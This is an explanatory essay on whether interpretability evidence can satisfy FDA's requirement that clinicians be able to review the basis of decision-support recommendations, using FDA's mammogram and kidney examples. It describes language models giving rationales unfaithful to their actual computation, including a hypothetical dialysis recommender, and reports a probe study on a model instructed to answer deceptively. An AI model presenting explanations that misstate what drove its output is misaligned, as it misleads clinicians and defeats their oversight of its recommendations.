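# Interpretability Evidence and Medical Rules That Require a Reviewable Basis for Software Recommendations

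## Medical software rules and ways of looking inside a model

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. It ranges from simple alerts about drug interactions to programs that rank treatments. For example, a program might read a cancer patient's diagnosis and demographics from the medical record and return a ranked list of chemotherapy drugs. The oncologist might then ask why the top drug ranked first.

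The oncologist might want the clinical grounds, which are the guidelines, studies, patient data and validation results that justify giving this drug to this patient. Or the oncologist might want a causal account of which inputs and internal computations made the program rank that drug first. Either can be available without the other. Medical software rules in the United States and Europe require that someone be able to review or interpret what certain programs recommend, and their wording could cover both kinds of explanation. Researchers have built tools for examining the inside of AI models, and these tools produce full or partial causal accounts. Whether these tools could help a developer satisfy the rules depends on what the rules require and how good the tools are.

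*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The oncologist gets the full study reports, an explanation of how the developer selected the studies, a short summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings from the drug labels. FDA treats that as enough for a doctor to check the recommendation independently. Another program in the guidance does the same job for depression treatments, but it doesn't supply the full reports or point out the best-matching studies or the label warnings, and FDA concludes that a doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendations.

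The depression program lacks mainly clinical grounds for its recommendations. In software this simple, the distinction between clinical grounds and the program's computation hardly matters, because the program ranks drugs using the same studies that justify them. In a neural network, the two can differ. A language model could rank the same drug first and cite the same studies even if those studies played no part in its computation.

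Early medical software also had trouble explaining its recommendations. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a 1981 paper by Swartout, describes the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and ask questions aloud. One asked the reason for a temporary dose reduction. Swartout, not the program, had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

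The program could partly explain itself by printing its own steps, for instance that when serum calcium is above 10, it sets a reduction factor to 0.75 and adds high calcium to a list of reasons. This causal account is exact, but it leaves out the medical reason for the step, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The code runs without that fact, although the programmer needed it to write the code. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

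Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found the same gap in MYCIN, a 1970s program that chose antibiotics by following several hundred rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight, but the program didn't include the reason, which is that the drug deposits itself in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Physicians, too, very often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed when Clancey's group asked them to. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later called such justifications design rationales that people supply after the fact. They help future readers interpret and improve a rule, but they don't prove it correct.

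Explaining what caused a rule-based program's recommendation took almost no extra work, but giving the clinical grounds for it was hard. The reverse is roughly true of language models. They produce guideline citations and physiological arguments on request, but nobody can tell from their code what produced a given answer.

### Devices and exempt software

US law treats much diagnostic and treatment software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, removed some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the device definition. Software that meets all four of the Act's criteria is non-device CDS and falls outside FDA's device regulation. Criterion 4 requires that the developer intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. A program that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so it cannot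 qualify for the exemption however well it explains its recommendations.

Decision support software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and FDA reviews it mainly for safety and effectiveness. *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (The Priority Review, 2026) lists two orders dated 30 November that show this approach. One covers software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue, and the other covers software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera capsule. FDA put both in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with "special controls", requirements specific to one type of device. For the capsule software, the controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. FDA has not yet settled how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and has asked for public comment (FDA, 2026).

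A device can therefore reach the market even if it is fairly opaque. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites the FDA's acknowledgement that the AI predictions of authorised devices are often hard to explain. An exempt program, by contrast, must let the doctor review the basis for its recommendations.

This also changes who looks at the evidence. For exempt software it is the clinician, who knows medicine and the patient but may have only minutes and has no training in reading neural networks. For a device it is first the regulator, whose specialists can study a technical file at length. In Europe, hospitals also have a role, because Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An outside auditor could run experiments on the model itself, which a doctor or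 hospital rarely can. As *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* points out, these rules set an outcome and leave the method open. They neither require evidence from inside a model nor rule it out, and evidence that is valuable to an auditor might be useless to a nurse.

### Evidence from outside the model

Validation results reveal the least about a model's internal workings. Developers run the program on patients whose outcomes they already know and count how often it is right. Doctors and regulators both need these results, and for a doctor they are part of the clinical grounds. But very different computations can produce the same score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, notes that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. *Explainable Machine Learning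 in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known medical example, in which a model for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific marks on the X-rays instead of signs of disease, a flaw that a test at the same hospitals would not expose.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average patient has a predicted risk of 10% and one patient has a predicted risk of 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medications subtract 1, which accounts for the 5-point difference.

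The doctor now knows that blood pressure moved the estimate most. The scores don't show how the model used blood pressure to reach the estimate, and they describe associations that the model learned, which need not be causes of disease. The same paper mentions a risk model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of complications, because asthma patients usually receive aggressive care. Suppose an attribution method gave asthma a score of −3 points in that model. The score could be an entirely correct partial causal account of the output, but it would be dangerous to treat it as a reason to worry less about an asthmatic patient.

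The scores may also be wrong. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's parameters, which is a bad sign in a method meant to explain the model. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, add that two classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can produce quite different rankings of the inputs. Each ranking may correctly describe its own classifier, since the two may work differently, so a doctor should be careful about reading a ranking as a fact about the disease.

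A language model can also write a rationale for its output. The rationale looks like clinical grounds and may contain good ones, but it may not describe what caused the output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Some programs of the 1970s displayed explanations that a programmer had typed in beforehand. Swartout objected that people could change the code and the text independently, so the explanation could stop matching what the program did. A language model generates a new rationale each time, but nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale matches the computation.

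*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, argues that lawmakers wrote explanation requirements with systems and decisions in mind, not transcripts of a model's reasoning. It suggests that compliance for these systems will more likely depend on reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

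A neural network works in layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to turn the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Internal evidence is evidence from those activations or weights. Collecting it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a deployed model often don't have, as Barez and colleagues observe.

A probe is the simplest kind. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, say whether the record in front of the model mentions kidney failure. The researcher runs the model on many records with known answers, saves the activations from one layer, and fits the classifier to them. The model itself doesn't change. In the common logistic form the probe computes

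$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With activations $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, weights $w = (1, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = 0.5$, the weighted sum is $2 - 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 1$, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. The probe puts the chance of kidney failure in the record at 73%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

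A probe only finds what the researcher thought to look for. It would be nice to read the concepts straight off the individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a large learned set, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps, an encoder that computes the features and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them:

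$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are what the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the following loss, in the standard form that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, as small as possible:

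$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a chosen number $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss.

For example, an SAE with three features might receive two activations, $x = (3, 1)$. If its encoder computes $x_1$, $x_2 - 1$ and $-x_1 - x_2$, the results are 3, 0 and −4, which ReLU turns into the features $f = (3, 0, 0)$. If the decoder turns each unit of the first feature into $(1, 0)$, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (3, 0)$. The squared error is 1, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$.

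If the SAE also switched on its second feature at strength 1, and the decoder turned that into $(0, 1)$, the reconstruction would be perfect. The loss would fall to $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$, so training would favor switching the feature on. At $\lambda = 2$, the loss would be 8 with the second feature on and 7 with it off, so the feature would stay off. The features an SAE learns therefore depend partly on a setting the researcher chose. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) mentions another way to enforce sparsity, which is to keep a fixed number of the strongest features and drop the rest.

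A feature is a candidate for something the model represents. A circuit is a set of internal components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a particular computation. A standard example in language models is the induction head. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again, this component finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it as the prediction. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a general ability. Others trace how the model produced a single answer to a single prompt, and the resulting map is called an attribution graph. An attribution graph is more relevant to a doctor's question about one patient.

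Circuits come closest to a full causal account, but they take the most effort to produce. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the computation. Most current methods also explain only one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while a treatment recommendation is usually a paragraph long.

### Finding information is different from showing its use

A probe that detects kidney failure in a model's activations shows that the activations contain that information, which is expected when the patient's record mentions it. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot show whether the information affected the model's choice of drug.

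*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from image models that count objects. These models divide a picture into patches and carry a list of activations for each patch from layer to layer. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the number of objects from the patches containing them, yet those activations had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object patches, but their activations did influence the answer. A plausible explanation is that the model takes its answer from a separate summary position, and that by the last layers information no longer moves there from the patches.

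The way to find out is an intervention. A researcher runs the model and notes the output, then runs it again on the same input while changing a chosen activation partway through, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output changes, and doesn't change when the researcher makes a random alteration of similar size, the activation mattered. With an SAE the researcher can remove a single feature by subtracting its share of the activations:

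$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of features to remove, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ what the decoder produces for one unit of it. In the small example above, removing the first feature means subtracting $3 \times (1, 0)$ from $(3, 1)$. The model continues from $(0, 1)$.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. The researchers instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's weights and once by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

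Removing 16 of the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still produced a valid "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not a sign of general damage.

The larger effect of the shared features is not very surprising, because the researchers had picked them partly for their influence on the output. The 6% is more informative, since it means that many of the features the probe relied on most had little effect on the model's answers. The size of the gap depends on the test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

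The way a researcher fits a probe can affect whether it finds a direction that the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes that only minimise prediction error with probes that are also penalised for large weights. Some directions in the activations that the network never uses will correlate slightly with the target by chance, and a probe without the penalty can rely on them. Such probes predicted the target but failed when the researchers intervened along their directions. The penalised probes found directions close to those found by another method, which optimises for the effect of interventions. The paper recommends choosing the size of the penalty by testing how well interventions along the probe's direction work. An auditor who receives only a probe's accuracy cannot tell whether such interventions would work.

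Interventions can also help check a written rationale. Suppose a language model recommends a cancer drug and writes that it chose the drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. An investigator could suppress the features that represent kidney function and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, but stays the same when random features are suppressed instead, that is good evidence that kidney function played a part. If suppressing the kidney features doesn't change the recommendation, the rationale is suspect but not disproved. The model may represent kidney function in several places, of which the investigator has found only one, and other parts of a network can sometimes make up for a missing component. Even a clear positive result would not show whether poor kidney function is a good reason to prefer this drug. The oncologist needs the trials and the drug label to judge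 that.

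## The US exemption for decision support, worked through FDA's mammogram example

Congress put the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law that gives FDA its authority over medical devices. To qualify, decision support software must meet four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as the electrodes and electronics that record a heartbeat.
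2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

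Even then, FDA can bring a type of software back under device regulation if it finds, after notice and public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Criterion 4 is the only one about explanation, and the statute doesn't define "basis". The criterion depends on what the developer intends. Evans and Ossorio (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* that the software doesn't have to succeed in explaining anything to a doctor. FDA usually judges intent by the manufacturer's own statements, so a developer might escape regulation just by writing on the label that doctors should check every recommendation.

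The two law professors argue that FDA need not accept a manufacturer's claim that it intends users to be able to review the basis of its software's recommendations independently. FDA could reject the claim by showing that the software is so opaque that its intended users are unlikely to understand the basis. To do that, FDA needs some idea of what a doctor has to understand. Its current answer is in the guidance of 6 January 2026, which it reissued with a small correction on 29 January.

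### What FDA recommends that developers provide

FDA groups its recommendations for Criterion 4 into four lettered items. Under (a), the software or its label should state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. Under (b), the software or its label should identify the medical information the software needs and explain how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.

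Item (c) calls for a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in three parts. The first summarizes the algorithm's logic or methods, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or AI. The second describes the data in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the patients in it resemble the doctor's own and whether the developer kept development and validation data separate. The third gives the results of the clinical studies that validated the algorithm and identifies any groups of patients for whom its performance varies widely or is untested.

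Under item (d), the output should include the relevant facts about the specific patient and flag anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted lab value.

Most of the list consists of clinical grounds: patient data, study results, and evidence that the program works for people like this patient. The summary of logic or methods describes the computation, but only in general terms, and a developer could write it before the program had processed any real patient's data. FDA gets closer to a causal account in the paragraphs after the list, where it writes that "being able to clearly understand how the logic was applied for the patient" will help a doctor understand the basis. Its examples are matching the patient's data to guideline criteria, comparing the patient with a reference database, and using a scheme to rank the options.

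FDA wants all this in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. It also warns against overloading the doctor, and recommends putting the information that matters for the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. A doctor would not have time to read a forty-page report on a model's circuits between appointments, but a one-sentence finding with a link to the full report might be fine.

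FDA adds that in some cases developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach meets Criterion 4. Evans and Ossorio suggested a similar test in 2018, in which a panel of doctors would look at the program's output and say whether it made sense to them. Such a test would identify an explanation that nobody can follow, but someone would have to examine the model to find out whether a clear explanation is false.

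None of the four items is mandatory. Developers may take an alternative approach as long as it lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation. FDA's guidance doesn't mention circuits, sparse features or probes, so a developer who wanted to use evidence from a model's internals would have to present it as an alternative approach or fit it into the four items.

### The mammogram follow-up tool

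Example 31 in FDA's list of software that remains a device is a program for doctors deciding what to do after a patient's yearly mammogram. It uses information from the medical record, including the findings in the latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarised its performance using the rates at which extra imaging and biopsies later detected cancer. The label gives the purpose, users, patient population and outputs. The decision isn't urgent, and FDA assumes the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies.

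FDA still concludes that the doctor cannot independently review the basis for the recommendations. It gives three reasons, and internal evidence would help much more with some than with others.

In FDA's example, the developer doesn't adequately disclose what information the program considers from the medical record or the radiologist's report. The developer can fix this by listing the fields it feeds into the program, which it already knows without examining the program's activations.

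Free text makes this a little harder, because a field called "radiologist's report" might hold dozens of facts, and a doctor could reasonably ask which of them the program uses. A probe could show that the activations contain the breast density mentioned in the report, but not that the program uses it. A simpler and more direct test would be to delete the sentence about density, run the program again and see whether the list changes. This requires no access to the model's internals.

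The doctor learns that the developer trained the algorithm on a large dataset, but not whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or how the cases break down by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors. FDA writes that without these details, the doctor cannot tell whether the results generalise.

A made-up calculation shows why it matters. The 100,000 cases could be 10,000 from each site, or 91,000 from one large hospital and 1,000 from each of the other nine. Suppose the split is the uneven one, and the program gives a suitable list for 92% of patients at the large hospital but only 70% elsewhere. Its overall score is

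$$0.91 \times 92\% + 0.09 \times 70\% \approx 90\%$$

A doctor at one of the small sites who relied on the label's 90% figure would be off by 20 percentage points for their own patients.

Internal evidence can't fix this, because the network's weights don't contain a table of patients by hospital, even though the training data shaped them. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature that responds to one hospital's report template. That would be a useful warning to the developer that the program could do worse at other hospitals, but the doctor would still need the breakdown of the cases and the results for each group.

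The program lists its recommendations without helping the doctor understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Evidence from inside the model is most likely to help with this gap, because "influenced" is a causal word.

Suppose the program suggests an additional ultrasound, and the developer wants the screen to say that the main factors were dense breast tissue and a sister's breast cancer. The developer could get that explanation from a feature attribution method without looking inside the model. Before displaying it, the developer might check it by suppressing the model's internal features that represent breast density and seeing whether ultrasound moves down the list.

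The doctor would never see this experiment. FDA found no short statement about inputs in words that doctors already use, and the experiment would only help the developer get that statement right. FDA doesn't make clear that the statement has to be specific to each patient. A general note that density and family history usually matter most might be enough, although it would poorly explain a result that depended on something else.

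Internal evidence could therefore help fix one of the three failures, though a developer might be able to fix that one without it. FDA bases its conclusion on the failures "taken together" and doesn't say whether any one of them would have been enough. It doesn't object to the algorithm having learned its recommendations from past cases. All three complaints concern missing information, which suggests that a program of this kind could qualify for the exemption if its developer disclosed enough.

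### A kidney-failure program that passes

FDA contrasts such failures with programs that it says satisfy Criterion 4. One applies practice guidelines to a patient's diagnosis, lab results and demographics to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The doctor can see which inputs the program uses and what quality of data it requires. The program identifies the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them, and comes with a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated it. For each patient, it describes how their information matches the guideline's criteria for each treatment and notes whether any expected input was missing from the record.

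This program does well almost automatically on the points where the mammogram tool failed, because it runs the guideline's own rules. An accurate description of its computation therefore also gives the clinical grounds for its output. If the program lists a treatment because the patient meets the criteria for it, the doctor can check that against the guideline without inspecting the software.

Another example that qualifies for the exemption is a program that tracks how many steps a day a patient with chronic lung disease walks and lists follow-up options such as a scan or a breathing test. The program doesn't simply apply a published guideline, but it has two main inputs, age and steps, and the developer provides a plain-language summary of how the algorithm analyses them, along with any validation studies as appropriate. The doctor can also compare the patient's averages with those of similar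 people in the database, and the program flags problems such as days with no step data.

A harder case, which FDA does not discuss, is one where a language model produces the kidney program's screen. Suppose the model recommends home dialysis and correctly lists the guideline criteria that the patient meets, but it put home dialysis first because a note in the record mentioned a long drive to the clinic. It would have done so even if the patient had not met the criteria. The doctor then has good clinical grounds for the recommendation but a false account of what caused it. Whether the program meets Criterion 4 depends on whether "basis" means the clinical grounds or the cause.

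### How the test changed between 2016 and 2026

The statute's wording has not changed since December 2016, but FDA has changed its reading of it several times. Under the demanding test in FDA's first draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), the intended user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The sources behind the recommendation had to be publicly available, like guidelines and published literature. FDA wrote that a doctor could not evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information or on information whose meaning the doctor couldn't be expected to understand independently.

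That test mostly concerns clinical grounds. A doctor who can reach the same answer from the guideline and the patient's chart doesn't need to know how the software reached it. The test would also have excluded nearly every program that learns new patterns from private hospital records, because no doctor could work out those patterns independently.

Companies objected mainly to the requirement that sources be public. *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Mulero, 2018) reports that athenahealth, a health records company, argued that the critical question was whether the software made the information available to its user. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, wanted transparency to cover the information underlying a recommendation but not the algorithm itself. Health IT Now, a coalition that promotes health software, told FDA that Congress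 had intended the data to be transparent to the user, but not the algorithms that process them.

Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* reports that FDA's second draft, in September 2019, dropped the same-recommendation test and the requirement for public sources. Doctors no longer had to be able to repeat the software's reasoning. But FDA didn't adopt the industry's line about algorithms. It asked developers to describe the data they had used and to explain to doctors, in plain language, the logic or rationale behind a recommendation. Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* quotes FDA as wanting this "regardless of the complexity of the software", a phrase that is still in the 2026 text.

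The final guidance of September 2022 gave a large role to automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated suggestions. FDA argued that the danger grows when a program offers a single answer or the doctor has little time. It also read the other three criteria more narrowly than many developers had expected, which moved more software into the device category. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* summarises the group's argument that FDA was exceeding its authority by regulating clinical practice and was violating the limits in the Cures Act. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked FDA what it had found since 2019 to justify expanding its authority, and what evidence on automation bias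 it had reviewed.

The 2026 guidance changes less about Criterion 4 than its critics might have hoped. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 without changing its overall approach to software for those decisions. The correction of 29 January deleted leftover references to urgent decisions from two pages. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address. FDA mentions AI techniques as one possible method but doesn't discuss how a developer should explain a neural network.

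### Clinical grounds or computation

AdvaMed and Health IT Now read "basis" as the information behind a recommendation. Criterion 4's stated purpose gives this reading some support, because Congress wanted doctors to be able to review the basis so that they would not rely primarily on the software. A doctor with the guideline, the studies and the patient's chart can form an independent judgment without seeing how the software works, much as they could judge a colleague's advice without inspecting the colleague's brain. The language model that recommends home dialysis would meet the criterion under this reading, because everything on its screen is true and the doctor can check it.

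This reading works less well for a program like the mammogram tool. If it recommends an ultrasound because of a pattern in 100,000 past cases, there may be no guideline that recommends one for the same reason. The validation results describe how well the program performs on groups of patients, but knowing which factors drove the recommendation helps the doctor judge whether this patient is an exception. If the main factor was another patient's biopsy, entered in this patient's chart by mistake, the doctor can discard the recommendation. That is presumably why FDA mentions key variables in this example and not in the kidney one, where the doctor can already check the recommendation against the guideline criteria.

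Evans (2024), in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, takes Criterion 4 to be about whether doctors can understand and critique what the software does. On this view, Congress left FDA to regulate tools that are too inscrutable for a professional to understand and critique. Evans thinks the recommendations in FDA's 2022 guidance are "considerably more lenient than the statute". Telling a doctor that a deep neural network uses "AI/ML techniques" technically summarises the method, but it does little to help the doctor understand a recommendation. Software that Congress wanted FDA to regulate could therefore escape regulation, and developers would have less reason to invest in making their programs explainable.

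The criticism is fair to item (c), which does offer AI techniques as a sample answer, but less fair to FDA's examples. The doctor who uses the mammogram tool knows that its algorithm learned from a large set of cases, and FDA says that isn't enough. A developer who relied on the list and ignored the examples would be taking a risk.

Evans and Ossorio had already asked whether an explanation would have to use fewer than 50 variables, or 10, or 5, and whether it would need a plausible causal mechanism or just a well-described statistical association. They imagine a program that makes accurate prognoses using the finding that cancer patients with green cars tend to live longer than those with red ones.

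Internal evidence from an intervention on that program could show beyond reasonable doubt that the color of the car had changed the program's prognosis for a patient. The doctor would still have no medical reason to believe the prognosis. They could discount it, which is a kind of independent review, but if the association was real, they would be ignoring accurate information. A causal account can much more easily give a doctor a reason to distrust a recommendation than a reason to accept it.

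FDA has not answered either question directly. It accepts statistical modelling, which suggests that a known biological mechanism isn't essential. Its guidance as a whole best fits a middle reading, in which the doctor always needs clinical grounds and, when a program has learned its recommendations from data, also needs to know roughly which inputs mattered. FDA never asks for an account of the internal steps between the inputs and the recommendation.

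The language model that shows correct guideline criteria but not the real reason for its ranking remains a problem for this middle reading. Its clinical grounds are sound, but its developer would be misdescribing the logic if the screen implied that the criteria produced the ranking. The developer could avoid that by labelling the criteria as supporting evidence rather than the program's reasoning, but then the doctor would have no account of how the logic applied to the patient. FDA says only that such an account "will aid" understanding, so a developer could argue that it is optional, though FDA could disagree and cite the mammogram tool.

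### Whether a learned feature could be part of the basis

FDA also writes that a recommendation should be based on information whose meaning the intended professional can be expected to understand independently. A neural network computes each recommendation using thousands of activations that mean nothing to a doctor. If those activations count as information that the recommendation is "based on", no neural network could qualify.

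FDA's own illustrations suggest a less demanding reading. In them, the software identifies its inputs, the inputs omit nothing material, and the developer describes the quality of the datasets or studies. These all concern the program's inputs and the evidence behind it. Under that reading, the activations between input and output don't have to be intelligible, just as a doctor doesn't have to read the kidney program's source code.

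The sentence matters more if a developer shows the doctor a learned feature as part of the basis. If the mammogram tool displayed "feature 8,112, strength 4.2", no doctor could be expected to understand it. A researcher might look at the reports that activate this feature and name it "dense breast tissue". If the tool displayed that name instead, the doctor would understand the words but might be wrong to trust them.

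Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 reports. Of these, 900 describe dense tissue, and the other 100 come from a hospital whose template includes a paragraph on density regardless of what the radiologist found. The label is right nine times out of ten, but doctors at that hospital would see "dense breast tissue" listed as a factor for patients who don't have it, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

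A potassium test is a useful comparison. The instrument first records an electrical or optical response, which a doctor can't use by itself. FDA treats software that converts this response into a potassium level as a device. The resulting level, say 4.0 mmol/L, is ordinary medical information that exempt software may use. Doctors can rely on it without knowing electrochemistry because others have validated the conversion.

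A raw feature is like the instrument's response. To make it more like the potassium level, a developer would have to give it a name that clinicians already use and test how often the name fits in new records from several hospitals. The developer would then have to intervene on the feature to show that it affected the recommendation. A feature that met these conditions could plausibly count as information that a doctor understands, though FDA has not said so. The comparison is only an analogy, since a feature derived from a text record isn't a signal in the sense of Criterion 1.

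Even then, the developer would have to explain why the doctor needs to see the feature. The mammogram report already states the patient's breast density in the radiologist's words. The feature adds only the claim that the model took density into account, which the doctor would already know from the line about key variables. Showing features makes more sense when the model has combined several facts into something that no single field contains, such as a pattern of worsening kidney function across years of notes, although the names of such features are also the hardest to verify.

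Many features will have no clinical name. A model could rely on a mixture of age, wording and test history that predicts cancer well but matches nothing in a textbook. A developer could not honestly present that as information whose meaning a doctor understands. It would be better to say that part of the recommendation comes from a pattern nobody can describe, and to offer the validation results as the reason for trusting it. FDA asks developers to tell doctors about unknowns, although the ones it lists concern missing or unexpected input data.

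### Images, signals and urgent decisions

Some software can't qualify for the exemption, whatever explanation it provides. The mammogram tool reads a radiologist's report, and FDA faults it only under Criterion 4. A program that analyzed the mammogram image instead would fail Criterion 1 and remain a device.

The same goes for signals and patterns. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. FDA also treats genetic sequences as patterns, including files that list only the variants in which a patient's DNA differs from a reference. It acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous sampling, so some cases will be borderline, but a better explanation can't change whether a program's input counts as a pattern.

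Evans argues that FDA reads Criterion 1 too broadly. She says Congress meant to exclude from the exemption software that takes images and signals directly from a device, but not software that works with images and results already stored in a patient's record, which doctors use every day. If a court agreed, much more software could qualify for the exemption, but it would have to meet Criterion 4. It would then be considerably more pressing to work out how to explain a neural network to a doctor.

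FDA doesn't consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It gives an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example of a device. Because the limit depends on the decision that the software is for, even an explanation that takes five seconds to read wouldn't qualify the software. FDA's concern is that a hurried doctor cannot consider other information, which might mean examining the patient or ordering a test. As Covington observes, FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

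### How much the guidance settles

All of this is FDA's interpretation of the statute. The guidance is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on every page, and FDA cannot punish a developer for ignoring it unless the developer has also broken the statute. A developer who disagrees about "basis" is free to act on their own reading and wait to see whether FDA objects.

Few companies will want to fight FDA's guidance. Evans explains that guidance can be binding in practice because complying is cheaper and safer than fighting. It is also hard to challenge in court. Judges often decline to hear a case before the agency has tried to enforce its view, on the grounds that guidance isn't a final action or that the dispute isn't yet ripe, so a company may have to wait until FDA is already acting against it. Evans thinks doctors could sue sooner, because courts have been more willing to hear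 early challenges when free speech is at stake.

If a case did reach a judge, FDA might lose. Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance* reports the Coalition's view that courts give guidance less deference than formal rules, and that the 2022 document departs far enough from the Cures Act for a court to reject FDA's interpretation. The Coalition is not neutral, but objections to FDA's reading come from opposite directions. The industry groups that commented in 2018 wanted the algorithm left out of Criterion 4, while Evans says the statute requires more understanding of the software than FDA does. If a court adopted the industry's reading, internal evidence would be irrelevant to the exemption. Under Evans's reading, a developer with a neural network would have to show that doctors can understand and critique the network's recommendations, so reliable evidence about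 its computation could become valuable.

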